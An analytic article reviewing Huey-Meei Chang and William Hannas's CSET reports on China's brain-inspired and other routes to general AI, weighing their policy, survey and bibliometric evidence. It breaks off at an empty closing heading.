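# Huey-Meei Chang's argument that China pursues brain-inspired paths to general AI

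## Chang's claim and its groundwork in Chinese policy and brain science, to 2021

Huey-Meei Chang is a specialist in Chinese science and technology at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research center at Georgetown University. In a series of reports, most of them written with CSET's lead analyst William Hannas, she argues that the Chinese state is pursuing general AI, meaning software that can handle many kinds of task and act on its own in situations nobody prepared it for. She says China is trying several routes at once, including large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and state-backed neuroscience programs to map the brain, imitate its workings in software and chips, and link it to computers. Observers who judge China by its language models alone could therefore miss progress on the other routes.

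Chang earned a degree in mathematical statistics, worked as a data analyst at Academia Sinica in Taiwan, and spent 12 years teaching the analysis of Chinese documents at US government agencies before joining CSET in 2019, according to her staff profile, CSET's *Huey-Meei Chang*. The reports draw on that skill, since their sources are mainly Chinese plans, journals and institute websites. She wrote nearly all of them with others, usually with Hannas named first. Nothing in them separates her ideas from his, so the argument is theirs jointly, except where Chang speaks alone.

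### The terms of the argument

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers. It learns to predict the next piece of a text. Developers then train it further, with human ratings or automatic rewards, to answer questions and carry out tasks. Scaling means improving such a model by giving it more adjustable numbers, data and computing power without changing its basic design.

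Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *China's Advanced AI Research*, prefer "general AI" to the more common "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). They argue that AGI has become tied to the human mind, and so to feelings, consciousness and morality, which a machine may not need in order to solve problems. Someone looking for a human-like machine might overlook a capable one that works differently. They also point out that the word order of the Chinese term, 通用人工智能, is "general artificial intelligence", so "general" describes the AI and does not refer to human general intelligence. The choice makes their claim easier to defend, because they treat "general AI" as a synonym for "advanced AI" and allow that it may be less capable than a person. By that definition, nearly every ambitious AI laboratory in the world is pursuing general AI.

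"Brain-inspired" is used just as loosely, and the same report sorts its uses into three grades. Inspiration by design means writing accurate mathematical descriptions of what a real brain does and running them on a computer to reproduce the behavior. De facto inspiration means imitating a mental skill, such as planning, with whatever algorithm works. Inspiration by default covers all AI, including LLMs, on the grounds that the idea of intelligence came from brains. Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2020) had already made these distinctions in *China AI-Brain Research*, and had named the strict, by-design kind as their main concern. A Chinese document's promise of 类脑 ("brain-like") research could refer to any of the three.

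Spiking neural networks are a good example of the strict kind. An ordinary artificial neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a number. If the sum is 0.6, it might output 0.6, and it will do so every time it gets those inputs because it keeps no trace of earlier ones. A spiking neuron stores charge. Suppose that half of its charge leaks away at each time step, that each input adds 0.6, and that the neuron fires when the charge reaches 1. With one input per step, its charge is 0.6 after the first step and 0.9 after the second. On the third step it reaches 1.05, so the neuron sends a single pulse and drops back to zero.

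With inputs of 0.4 it would never fire, since the charge creeps up toward 0.8 and stays there. Timing matters too. Two inputs of 0.8 in a row give 1.2 and a pulse, but put two silent steps between them and the charge gets only to 0.9. (The 2020 study attributes this "integrate-and-fire" behavior to most machine learning. Ordinary networks in fact lack it.)

Proponents hope that networks of such units, which do little work while silent, could learn from few examples and use very little power, like the brain, which runs on about 25 watts. Christof Koch, chief scientist of the Allen Institute, an American brain research center, read the 2020 study before publication and cautioned that serious hardware and algorithm limits hold back these advantages.

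### Brain science in Chinese plans

Chinese planners took up brain science well before they took up AI by name. The State Council, China's cabinet, put brain science and cognition among eight leading topics of basic research in its science plan for 2006 to 2020. *脑科学与类脑研究概述* (an overview of brain science and brain-inspired research; Pu, Xu and Tan, 2016) quotes the agenda, which runs from the molecular basis of brain disease to "brain-style" information processing and dialogue between brains and computers. Hannas and colleagues found that AI first appeared in a ministry-level notice in July 2015. A year later, a national program ranked brain science and brain-inspired research fourth among its major projects and did not list AI.

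They infer that China was doing research linking brains and machines before it took AI seriously as a field. The dates are better evidence of when officials adopted the terms than of when the research began. One of the early brain centers they cite, at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, has operated since 2002, and its program includes computer vision, speech processing and machine learning, all now called AI.

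In 2012 the Chinese Academy of Sciences began a ten-year brain-atlas project with a budget of 600 million yuan, about $84 million. It aimed to describe how groups of nerve cells in different regions work together, without tracing every connection. In 2015 the academy widened the project to include brain-inspired AI, and its scientists called the result the world's first practical integration of the two fields. But Koch told the CSET team in July 2020 that the project had so far "netted only modest new scientific insights", and the team noted the absence of papers in top-ranked journals. His remark, quoted in a footnote, concerns only this project, and a month later he praised the work of a brain-imaging institute in Suzhou.

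The government approved the China Brain Project, the larger undertaking, in March 2016 as a 15-year program. Its design is known as "one body, two wings". The body is basic research on how nerve cells produce cognition, which the Society for Neuroscience's *Q&A* about the project calls the "central pillar". One wing is the diagnosis and treatment of brain disease. The other is brain-inspired computing and brain-computer interfaces, which pass signals between a brain and a machine.

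The project's scientists tied it to general AI. In November 2016 the neuroscientist Pu Muming (also known as Mu-ming Poo) and five colleagues described the program in the journal *Neuron*. They called "making a general AI that is capable of multitasking, learning, and self-adapting" a grand challenge. They complained that machine learning relied on brute-force optimization, starting from simple and fairly uniform networks that needed large amounts of labeled data. In their view, the brain offered better designs: many types of neuron, connections that strengthen or disappear with use, feedback between regions, and rules for turning short-term memories into lasting ones. Systems built on these principles should need less training data, or even learn without labels.

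The Chinese version of the paper is a little milder here, using 更具有普遍性的AI (roughly "AI with more generality") rather than the standard term for general AI. In January 2016 Zeng Yi and two colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation (CASIA) went further, writing that brain-inspired research would eventually "reach and go beyond human-level intelligence". These statements are good evidence of what leading researchers wanted but weaker evidence of what the state had decided, since several of these authors ran institutes that stood to gain from the funding.

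### What the 2017 AI plan says about general AI

According to CSET's summary of the 2022 report, China follows a national strategy to lead the world in AI by 2030, "including by pursuing 'general AI'". The first part is plainly right. The State Council's New Generation AI Development Plan (*新一代人工智能发展规划*, July 2017) sets a goal of world-leading theory, technology and applications by 2030. It also calls for major breakthroughs by then in brain-inspired intelligence, alongside autonomous, hybrid and swarm intelligence, and uses the term 类脑 ("brain-inspired") some 20 times.

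The term for general AI, 通用人工智能, occurs once, at the end of the first entry in a list of eight basic theories, where the State Council asks for research on "data-driven" mathematical models and theories of general AI. That entry deals with big data, while brain-inspired computing has its own entry, the seventh. English readers could easily miss the single mention, because DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) translates the term as "common AI".

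Other passages describe something close to general AI without naming it. The State Council wants machine learning that generalizes strongly, and "hybrid" systems of people and machines whose learning and thinking approach or exceed the human level. In their 2021 article *China's "New Generation" AI-Brain Project*, Hannas and Chang also count the hybrid entry as brain research, which brings their total to two of the eight theories. Still, general AI is a research topic in the plan, not one of its announced goals, and the one explicit mention of it points toward data-driven methods. Brain-inspired AI is a national priority in the plan, where the State Council groups it with advanced machine learning and quantum computing as long-range research that might change the whole approach to AI. The further claim that China is pursuing a brain-inspired route to general AI depends on the scientists'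 own papers.

Research funding followed a similar pattern. In 2018 the National Natural Science Foundation, the main source of grants to individual scholars, made AI a separate category with seven subdivisions, one of which was AI inspired by cognition and neuroscience. Hannas and colleagues acknowledge that many of the projects they found in that subdivision fall outside brain research or fail the strict test of inspiration by design.

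Lu, in *China Brain Project*, dates the Brain Project's launch to September 2021, after six years of preparation, with 59 projects in the first phase and a budget of about 3.2 billion yuan. The projects fall under five headings: the principles of cognition, disorders that impair it, brain development in children and adolescents, brain-inspired computing with brain-computer intelligence, and shared technical platforms. An even split would give the computing heading about 640 million yuan, but we can't tell from the total how officials divided it.

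In Scientific American's *Q&A*, one of the scientists behind the project argued that early diagnosis of disease could not wait for a full understanding of the brain's circuits, which the scientist estimated would take 20 years for a rodent and perhaps 30 or 40 for a human. That estimate counts against expecting general AI soon from a faithful copy of the brain. China was also short of people who turn brain data into models. In 2020 *Computational neuroscience*, a review of that field, still described the country as a gap on the world map, though one with great potential.

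### The 2020 study and its survey

When Hannas, Chang and three colleagues published their study in September 2020, the Brain Project had official approval but would not launch for another year. Other funding was already in place, including a $1.5 billion budget for a single "brain intelligence" park in Shanghai. The team examined plans and papers, counted institutes and journal articles, and judged the effort credible and worthy of "respect and cooperation". They rated the chance of China reaching AGI soon as low and found no sign of an imminent breakthrough. They were less confident in ruling out troublesome results beyond ten years, whether from this research or from AI in general.

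Jennifer Wang, the computational neuroscientist on the study's team, cautioned about the wave of new institutes. She wrote that some provincial institutes were "happy to take the extra funding in 2016" and carry on with the research they were already doing. She also saw a core of scientists, mostly in Beijing and Shanghai, who were genuinely interested in extracting general computing principles from brain data. A count of institutes with "brain-inspired" in their names would mix the two groups.

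To learn what Chinese researchers expected, the team sent an anonymous online questionnaire to nearly 850 of them between January and March 2020. Of these, 390 worked on brain-inspired AI (the "specialists") and 452 worked in AI or neuroscience more broadly (the "generalists"). Only 49 sent complete replies, or 5.8 percent. The spring holiday and the outbreak of COVID-19 had fallen in the middle of the survey. Turned back into people, the main results look like this:

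| Answer | Reported share | People |
|---|---|---|
| Brain-inspired AI will lead to AGI: all | 74% | 36 of 49 |
| The same: specialists | 83% | 20 of 24 |
| The same: generalists | 64% | 16 of 25 |
| Brain-inspired AI is a normal step in AI research | 39% | 19 of 49 |
| It is "transformational" | 35% | 17 of 49 |
| It is one of many parallel approaches | 27% | 13 of 49 |
| Weak basic research is an obstacle for China | 92% | 45 of 49 |

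AGI here meant intelligence equal to or better than a human's, a stricter standard than the "general AI" of the later reports. Of those who expected AGI, 63 percent, or about 22 people, thought it was more than ten years away. The generalists were evenly split on the timing, while the specialists leaned toward more than ten years.

Even if the 49 had been chosen at random, the sample would be too small for precise estimates. The true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 64 to 93 percent among specialists and from about 45 to 80 percent among generalists. The difference between the groups amounts to four or five people, and chance alone would produce one that large more than one time in ten.

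One in 17 of the people approached chose to answer, and people who believe in a field may be more willing to fill in a form about it. The specialists' careers also depended on the field. The share expecting AGI among everyone approached could be anywhere from 4 percent, if all those who didn't answer disagreed, to 98 percent, if they all agreed.

So the survey shows that some working researchers, including some outside the specialty, held this belief, but it cannot show how common the belief was. In the AGI question, respondents were also not asked whether the brain offered a better route than the alternatives. On a separate, more relevant question, about 84 percent, or 41 people, expected brain-inspired AI to have more impact over the next five years than competing approaches, but LLMs dominated that period.

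In 2021, Hannas and Chang presented the argument to a defense readership in *PRISM*, a journal of the US National Defense University. They repeated the figures of 74 and 83 percent as the views of "China's AI scientists" and brain-inspired specialists, but omitted the head counts and the generalists' 64 percent. They wrote that AGI was not imminent, by which they meant within five years, but was "possible in some form by the end of the decade". The article's new evidence concerned capacity more than results. It covered Chinese authors' share of papers at AI conferences, the supply of laboratory monkeys, and the founding in 2020 of BIGAI, a state-backed institute in Beijing devoted to general AI.

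They took the 2017 plan's phrase "first-mover advantage" to suggest that a country's early lead in AI would reinforce itself until no rival could catch up. The State Council used the phrase in a passage about strategic opportunity and national innovation, and did not describe a self-reinforcing lead.

The article's quotations from senior scientists are stronger evidence that general AI was a respectable aim in China, though the scientists differ on how to reach it. Tan Tieniu, then a deputy head of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, wrote in the Communist Party's main theoretical journal that the move from narrow to general AI was an "inevitable trend", but the quoted passage does not mention the brain. Xu Bo, the director of CASIA, saw "autonomous evolution" as the bridge to general AI. Only Shi Luping, who led the team behind Tsinghua University's brain-inspired Tianjic chip, based the case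 for general AI on brain-like hardware. Shi argued that it was the best time to develop AGI because electronic neurons and synapses could now match the brain's energy use.

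## Counting institutes and papers, 2022 to 2024

Until 2021 the argument rested largely on government plans and senior scientists' stated goals. In July 2022 Hannas and colleagues tried to show who was doing the work by naming ten organizations for each of three routes to general AI. The first is "mainstream" computation, meaning LLMs and other data-intensive machine learning. The second is brain-inspired research, which for them includes mapping the brain and copying it in software. The third is brain-computer interfaces, where they also included chips modeled on nerve cells.

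They chose organizations for their standing, publications and declared aims, so the lists mix different kinds of evidence. Several of the clearest declarations came from companies building ever larger models. Alibaba's research arm released a model with 10 trillion parameters (adjustable numbers) in 2021 and hoped to bring it close to human level on the way to general AI. Huawei assumed in its five-year investment plan that general AI would arrive by 2030. But the interface list includes a center at Ruijin Hospital in Shanghai whose stated purpose is to treat depression and similar illnesses. One of its directors has written about the role of emotion-reading devices in general AI, but that is weak evidence that the center is a major general AI project.

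Giving each of the three routes ten names also makes them look equal in size, although the team wrote that data-heavy methods were "the main focus of resources and attention" in China as elsewhere.

### What the institutes do

CASIA, founded in 1956, is on both the mainstream list and the interface list. In 2021 it announced Zidong Taichu, a model with 100 billion parameters that handles text, images and sound. It has also built a robot that inserts flexible electrodes into animals' brains. CASIA is missing from the brain-inspired list, even though Zeng Yi runs a center for brain-inspired intelligence there and another group maps the connections between brain regions. A CASIA team has also proposed making each artificial neuron more complex instead of making networks larger, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Chinese Scientists Establish Brain-Inspired Network Model to Bridge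 AI, Neuroscience* (2024).

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), founded in 2018, is on the brain-inspired list. It aims to combine neuroscience with computing to build "strong" AI, and it has released software platforms for simulation. But it also developed Wudao 2.0, a large model that Hannas and colleagues compare to OpenAI's GPT-3.

BIGAI is on the mainstream list, although its director, Zhu Songchun, rejects the mainstream method. Zhu, who spent 18 years at the University of California, Los Angeles, wants machines that learn many tasks from little data. The institute aims to develop a "grand unified theory" of intelligence and an autonomous agent that can perceive, decide and cooperate.

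Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence shares staff with both BAAI and BIGAI. Its vice dean, Huang Tiejun, also led BAAI and studies brain-like chips and machine vision. Yang Yaodong, who has posts at the institute and at BIGAI, studies how groups of programs learn by trial and reward. The university also has a brain research institute allied with one at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

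Hannas and colleagues sorted organizations by route, but most organizations follow more than one. This overlap supports Chang's claim that China is trying several approaches. It also means a count of organizations can't measure how much money or talent goes to the brain-inspired one.

### How the Tianjic chip runs two kinds of network

Tsinghua University's Center for Brain-Inspired Computing Research, founded in 2014, draws on seven departments. Its best-known product is the Tianjic chip, which Shi Luping's team presented in *Towards artificial general intelligence with hybrid Tianjic chip architecture* (2019). Ordinary and spiking neural networks send information in different forms, so engineers usually build separate hardware for each. The team thought this separation was slowing progress toward AGI.

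Ordinary and spiking artificial neurons both start by multiplying inputs by weights and adding up the results, and on the Tianjic chip they share the circuits for this step. Engineers can set each core (one of the chip's many small processors) either to then pass on a number, like an ordinary neuron, or to build up charge and fire, like a spiking one. A core can also take in one form of signal and send out the other, so the two kinds of network can work together.

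Luping Shi's team at Tsinghua University put a single Tianjic chip on a riderless bicycle, where it detected and tracked objects, responded to voice commands, avoided obstacles and kept the bicycle balanced, all at once. In *Professor Luping Shi's team published a cover paper in Nature*, the university describes Tianjic as the world's first hybrid chip of this kind. The demonstration is good evidence that one chip can run several specialized networks together, but not that joining them produces general ability, since each network did only the job its designers had given it.

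### A brain-inspired answer to forgetting

In 2023 Zhang Tielin, Xu Bo and colleagues published a paper in *Science Advances* on catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose old knowledge when they learn something new. The problem can occur even in a network with two inputs and two weights, whose output is the sum of each input times its weight. Say the network has learned to output 1 when the inputs are 1 and 0, using weights of 1 and 0, and must now learn to output 0 when both inputs are 1.

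Its current answer to the new question is 1. Standard training corrects the error by lowering both weights equally, to 0.5 and −0.5. The new answer is now right, but the old one has dropped from 1 to 0.5. If training had changed only the second weight, to −1, both answers would be right.

A network learning a new task must change the right connections and leave the others alone. One established method, elastic weight consolidation, estimates how much each weight mattered for earlier tasks and makes the important ones harder to change. Zhang and colleagues' method, abbreviated NACA, instead imitates chemicals such as dopamine, which adjust how readily the brain's connections change. The Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences calls this property "metaplasticity" in its notice about the method.

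During training, NACA uses signals about the expected result to set levels of a simulated chemical at selected connections. Each connection follows a local rule, growing stronger or weaker according to the activity of the neurons it joins. The chemical level changes the effect of that rule, but not proportionally. NACA saves computation because it does not send error signals backward through every layer of the network, as standard training does.

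The team first tested NACA on recognizing handwritten and spoken digits, where it was accurate with much less computation. They then ran five tests, on digits, letters, mathematical symbols, photographs and gestures, in which new classes arrived in batches. NACA caused far less forgetting than standard training, and it needed less computation than either standard training or elastic weight consolidation. The researchers also mapped the changes in the network and found that NACA had altered relatively few connections.

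This work is brain-inspired in a fairly strict sense, because it uses a simplified version of a specific biological mechanism. But classifying small images and sounds is far from general AI, and the tests don't show whether the method would work in a network with billions of weights.

Researchers outside China have also used this approach. Velez and Clune (2017), working in the United States, had already simulated the spread of such chemicals for the same purpose in *Diffusion-based neuromodulation can eliminate catastrophic forgetting in simple neural networks*. A team led by Google DeepMind in London also drew on neuroscience to develop elastic weight consolidation. *A neuro-inspired computational model of life-long learning and catastrophic interference* explains that the method's inspiration included the finding that learning two different movements strengthens connections on separate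 branches of the same neurons.

### The watchboard and Wuhan

Hannas and colleagues wanted to use their 2022 lists in a "watchboard", a system that would search Chinese journals, news and websites for 100 to 200 keywords and alert analysts to signs of progress. The signs included new computing centers, increased breeding of laboratory monkeys and well-known researchers disappearing from view. They proposed a staff of eleven.

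Their main example of the need for it was a development in Wuhan that they had missed themselves. In May 2021 a large AI computing center opened there, and CASIA, Huawei and a local development zone announced a "general AI platform" for the city. The team had earlier seen a clue, a $10.2 million grant to a Wuhan professor for mapping whole brains, but set it aside as an outlier. The 69 other grants for AI and brain research that they counted for 2018 totaled $8.1 million.

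That grant was for brain science, but the platform had more to do with large models. CASIA used the Wuhan center to run Zidong Taichu, which the team notes was inspired by GPT-3. So the surprise in Wuhan was largely a Chinese effort to follow OpenAI. The team wrote about the city again in *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025).

### The 850 papers

In July 2023 CSET published *China's Cognitive AI Research*, in which Hannas, Chang, neuroscientist Max Riesenhuber and data scientist Daniel Chou examined Chinese scientists' publications. They listed mental abilities that AI lacked or handled badly and sorted them into a dozen categories of search terms. Some categories, such as self-awareness, recalled experience and brain-like hardware, are specific to minds and brains. Others, including perception, pattern recognition and reinforcement learning, cover much of ordinary machine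 learning.

The team searched in Chinese and English for papers from 2018 to 2022 and found about 500. It discarded some and scored the rest, giving two points for an expert's approval and one each for a good journal, national funding, citations and downloads. It then searched for the names of authors whose papers had at least three points, which brought the total to 506. Next, the team searched for leading scientists from earlier CSET research and looked at papers featured on the websites of Chinese AI institutes, among other sources. After discarding more papers, it had 850.

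Chang and her colleagues recorded three or four authors for each paper, about 1,760 people in all, from 370 Chinese institutions. They concluded that China was actively researching general AI and had a broad base of talent, most concentrated in Beijing.

The first conclusion is sound if "general AI" means work on abilities that would make AI more general. It offers little evidence that this work uses the brain as a guide, because the team accepted papers that were brain-inspired only in the looser "de facto" sense. In an endnote, the team even classes LLMs as an example of "cognitive AI", although its search did not focus on them.

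The papers don't show how common such research was, because the team left out thousands of routine ones on subjects such as self-driving cars and surveillance. According to the 2022 study, the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences published 1,316 AI papers in Chinese journals in 2020 alone, while the 850 papers include 104 from that university over five years. The team also didn't run the same search for another country. A search for American papers on memory, planning and learning from few examples would surely have found plenty, so the count can't show that China favors these topics more than its rivals do.

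The finding about who leads the field is partly circular. Of 20 organizations the 2022 study had picked out, 17 appeared among the 850 papers, averaging 25.2 papers each against 3.9 for all Chinese institutions. The team took this as confirmation of their earlier choices, but they had used known scientists and institutes to find some of the papers, which would have raised those institutes' totals. The search did reach beyond those institutes. One of the ten most prolific authors, whom the team already knew from earlier research, worked at the China University of Petroleum.

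The team also reported that five Beijing institutions accounted for 587 papers, or 70 percent of the collection. The total comes from adding up these tallies:

| Institution | Papers | Share of 850 |
|---|---|---|
| Peking University | 153 | 18% |
| CASIA | 152 | 18% |
| Tsinghua University | 139 | 16% |
| University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences | 104 | 12% |
| BIGAI | 39 | 5% |
| Sum | 587 | 69% |

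A joint paper by two of the five counts twice in this sum, and joint papers must have been common. Xu Bo, for example, directs CASIA and is also a dean at the academy's university. If all 104 of the university's papers also carried CASIA's name, and all 39 of BIGAI's carried Peking University's, the five would have produced at most 444 different papers, or 52 percent. The average of 3.9 papers for 370 institutions implies about 1,440 institutional credits in all, and the five account for about 41 percent of them. Beijing is still well ahead, but 70 percent is too high as a share of papers.

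The team also acknowledged that it had no access to the full text of Chinese theses and that countries may not publish their most strategic research. Outsiders can inspect the 850 papers but can't reproduce the expert judgments used to select them. The team conceded that modeling human cognition might not be the quickest or most likely path to AGI.

Hannas and colleagues were less careful about official intent. They said the 2017 AI plan had announced it, though the plan mentions general AI only once. Heide, in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, finds that later documents rarely mention general systems either. He dates the growth in official interest to April 2023, when the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, called for attention to the development of general AI. Hannas and colleagues cite the same meeting in an endnote. It is much better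 evidence than the plan of what the leadership wanted, but it does not show a preference for brain-inspired methods. Heide reports that policymakers saw computing power as a major challenge, which is mainly a concern for people who train large models.

### BIGAI, brain-computer interfaces and Chang's own account

Chang was first author, with Hannas, of a profile of BIGAI that CSET published in May 2023. They report that the institute chose not to build very large language models and had recruited about 30 top scientists who had studied at leading American and British universities. CSET's *Summary of Spotlight on Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence* adds that the institute has room for a staff of 1,000. Zhu told state bodies that the project mattered as much as "two bombs, one satellite", the program that gave China nuclear weapons and its first satellite.

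A director seeking support has good reason to talk like that, but the state did back the institute, which in October 2022 became the host of China's only national key laboratory for general AI. BIGAI is the clearest case for Chang's argument because it is a state institute that openly pursues general AI and deliberately avoids scaling. It is less clear how far it depends on neuroscience. The profile describes its research as work on "brain cognition and neuroscience", yet a year earlier the same two authors had listed it under mainstream computation.

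The evidence for brain-computer interfaces as a route to general AI is weaker. In *Bibliometric Analysis of China's Non-Therapeutic Brain-Computer Interface Research*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2024) collected 663 papers and 114 patents that they judged relevant to enhancing healthy people's minds. They started from 1,562 papers, and their two neuroscience experts, working separately, agreed on the relevance of only 106. The study did have an outside check, in that 13 of 15 working scientists who had won a Chinese award for interface research had written papers in the collection.

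Most of the research used electrodes on the scalp, which one expert, Jennifer Wang, compared to "listening to a concert through walls". The other expert, Riesenhuber, thought the signals were already good enough to detect attention, fatigue or mood, but called using such devices to control drones a gimmick for now. He expected implants to carry far more information in the near future. The team judged Chinese work on scalp devices comparable to that of other advanced countries and said that work on implants was catching up.

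None of this amounts to general AI. The team wrote in an endnote to the 2023 study that only a few of 4,078 Chinese papers on interfaces focused specifically on AGI. They also cite official guidelines from February 2024 as an unambiguous statement that enhancement is a goal, but the passages they reproduce only define "augmentative" research as one of five types.

In a July 2024 interview with Mercy Kuo for *The Diplomat*, Chang called China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 "plausible, even probable". She said the United States was ahead in chips, China was ahead in talent, and neither had an advantage in data. She defined general AI as AI at or above the human level, a stricter definition than the 2022 report's. She acknowledged that she and her colleagues had stressed the alternative routes "at the risk of slighting" China's work on LLMs, and she put the number of Chinese LLMs at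 around 300. She suggested that the brain-inspired models of Zeng and Zhu might one day be combined with LLMs, and that AGI would then become "a real possibility".

Chang went on to say that the West was attached to "the one-horse paradigm of LLMs", which might lead to a dead end, and that China "lacks this encumbrance". The CSET studies of 2022 to 2024 show that Chinese researchers were trying other methods alongside LLMs, but the team never surveyed Western research in the same way, so the studies offer no support for the claim about the West.

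## The case against relying on large language models, 2025

Six months after Chang complained of the West's "one-horse paradigm", her team made the complaint the subject of a full report, *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*. Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025) argue that LLMs may never reach general AI, and that China funds other routes as well as LLMs while Western companies have concentrated on LLMs alone. If LLMs fall short, they argue, the West will have few alternatives and China may reach general AI first.

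The team defined general AI more strictly than in 2022, requiring a system to match or exceed most human cognitive skills across a wide range of tasks. That makes the first step of the argument easier to defend, because a very capable LLM can still fail to meet the definition. The January report still avoided the term AGI, but the team's next two studies used it. Kuo quotes Hannas and Chang in *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence Myths and Misinformation* as saying that the Chinese and English terms are interchangeable.

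### The alleged weaknesses of LLMs

An LLM writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each using patterns learned from large amounts of text. Hannas and colleagues trace most of its faults to that design. It has processed descriptions of heavy boxes but never lifted one, so its words have no grounding in the physical world. It fills gaps by blending what it has processed and doesn't store facts separately, so it can produce a plausible invention (a "hallucination") as readily as a fact. Training also takes a lot of money and electricity, and developers have to retrain a model to add more knowledge than fits in a prompt.

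Their most serious charge is that LLMs lack a core "reasoning engine". They see no theoretical reason to expect reasoning to emerge as models get better at predicting the next word. Developers had already found that models do better when they write out intermediate steps, a technique called chain of thought. Asked for 17 × 24, a model might write 17 × 20 = 340, then 17 × 4 = 68, and add the two to get 408. Each line becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next. They think this technique probably explains the gains of OpenAI's o1 model, but they regard it as a patch that does not give LLMs the reasoning engine they lack.

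That argument concerns how the models work inside, and it doesn't settle what they can do. If a system solves problems it has never seen, it hardly matters whether it has a part dedicated to reasoning, and by 2026 LLM-based systems were proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. The team also pointed to tests, but for the finding that LLMs' vast memory for text hides weak reasoning, it cited a single paper, co-written by Zhu Songchun, the director of BIGAI.

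Western researchers make the same complaints, and the team cites them first, including Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and François Chollet, then at Google. The team also gives the opposing view of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who thinks models that predict the next symbol are already reasoning.

### What the Chinese scientists want instead

Hannas and colleagues report "a high degree of skepticism" among leading Chinese scientists about whether LLMs can reach general AI "by themselves". A person could share that skepticism and want either to abandon scaling or only to supplement it.

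Zhu comes closest to rejecting LLMs outright. He says making existing models bigger "cannot achieve general artificial intelligence", and he compares China's LLM work to climbing Mount Everest when the goal is the moon. In his view, LLMs have no cognitive architecture and can't reason about causes or mathematics. He had earlier worked on data-driven AI himself. In 2005 he built the first large collection of labeled images, according to BIGAI's *Science杂志报道中国科研团队AGI突破* (2025), the institute's copy of a feature in the journal *Science*.

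Even Zhu has a use for large models. In March 2025 he called the relationship "symbiosis", as Hannas and colleagues record in a note to their Wuhan study. He compared the models to the human subconscious, which supplies perception and memory, and proposed building a decision-making system on top of them.

Zeng Yi is building a general AI platform from spiking neural networks. He believes people can make AI that is "truly meaningful and beneficial to humans" only by mirroring the brain's structure and the way evolution works. This is brain-inspired AI in the strict sense. But the quotation dates from October 2022, weeks before ChatGPT appeared, and doesn't mention LLMs.

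Tang Jie, who designs LLMs and founded the model company Zhipu, thinks scaling "still has a long way to go" but doubts that it guarantees general AI. He wants models "embodied in the world" and expects brain research to yield ideas, but says a machine needn't work the way a brain does. Huang Tiejun also expects scaling to keep working. He sees three routes to general AI: big data, a body that learns by trial and reward, and a copy of the brain. He thinks general AI will need all three together.

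Zhang Yaqin, a former president of the search company Baidu, proposes combining large models with physical laws and structured stores of facts. Xu Bo and Pu Muming propose improving the standard training method or replacing it with rules closer to the brain's, but they expect that giving LLMs a body and an environment will help them progress toward general AI.

Some of these people are competitors. Zhu called six leading Chinese AI companies overvalued, according to the China Media Project, and Tang's company was one of the six. Zhu may be right that LLMs are a dead end, but he founded an institute on that premise, and the institute has something to lose if he is wrong.

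### AI driven by values

Zhu wants AI to run on values instead of data. Such a system must handle an unlimited range of tasks, including ones nobody defined in advance. It must also set its own tasks, using its built-in values to decide which are worth doing.

In a much simplified example, a household robot assigns a value of 1 to its own battery and 3 to a child's comfort. If it comes across a crying child when its battery is low, it sets itself the task of finding a toy, without being ordered to, because comforting the child scores higher than recharging. BIGAI's test for general AI covers five levels of value, from basic self-interest to the good of the group, as well as skills such as vision, language and movement.

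Hannas and colleagues think an AI with the right values built in would suit the Chinese state. Officials can't look inside an LLM to see why it gave an answer, and training can't guarantee that it will avoid forbidden answers. They argue that such an AI would stay within the Communist Party's limits and reinforce its ideology, "potentially forever".

The motive is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Zhu says that a large model must understand human values before the country can rely on it in important parts of the economy, and that trust between people rests on shared values. The quoted passages don't mention the Party. The team itself linked "group value" to the Party's socialist values. Four months later, in the Wuhan study, Hannas and colleagues stated as fact that the values serve partly to safeguard the Party's priorities, citing their January report.

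They also don't show that Zhu's system would keep to its values more reliably than an LLM does. The state has found LLMs controllable enough to allow. Regulators issued rules for generative AI services in July 2023, and Chinese companies continued to release hundreds of models.

### How far China is investing in other routes

To see whether research matched the public statements, the team searched for papers since 2021, mainly by Chinese authors, that mentioned both LLMs and general AI. A database gave 35 and the web another 43. The lead analyst discarded 15 of the 78 as off topic. A subject expert read the other 63 and picked out 24 as examples of work on the LLM problems that stand in the way of general AI. Judging by their titles, the 24 divide like this:

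| Subject | Papers |
|---|---|
| Adapting, extending, using or surveying LLMs and related models | 8 |
| Testing or criticizing LLMs | 8 |
| Brain-inspired methods | 3 |
| Other theories of learning | 2 |
| An embodied agent, a test for general AI, and a light-based chip | 3 |

A third of the papers on the list are ordinary work on improving or using LLMs. One of them presents ChatGPT as a new opportunity for economics and social science. Another third is about faults in LLMs, which researchers also study when they want to fix them.

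The team thought the scientists' public statements gained credibility because Tang, Zhang, Xu, Zhu and Zeng had co-written some of the 24 papers. This reasoning holds for Xu and Zeng, who wrote the three brain-inspired papers with their colleagues. But Tang's paper is about controlling a language model's output, and Zhang's is about personal assistants that run on LLMs. Zhu co-wrote six of the papers, so a quarter of the list comes from one critic and his co-authors.

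Official documents are better evidence. In May 2023 the Beijing Municipal Government (2023) set out 21 measures to promote general AI. Of the five measures on research, four cover large models' algorithms, training data, evaluation, and the software and hardware they run on. The fifth is to explore new paths, namely general agents, embodied intelligence and brain-inspired intelligence. Another six measures cover computing power and data, the main ingredients of large models. So the city put most of its effort behind LLMs. But it also named brain-inspired research as a possible route to general AI, which the State Council had not done in its 2017 plan.

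Wu Zhaohui said in March 2024 that China must explore general AI "in multiple ways". The team introduces him as a vice president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, but according to their notes he was still a vice minister of science when he said it, which gives the remark more weight. He listed embodied, group and hybrid human-machine intelligence, but not brain-inspired AI. However, the National Natural Science Foundation included "new-generation brain-inspired AI" in its January 2025 guide for grant applicants. National officials evidently want to keep several routes open, though none of these passages gives a sum of money.

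### The claim about the West, and the solar-panel analogy

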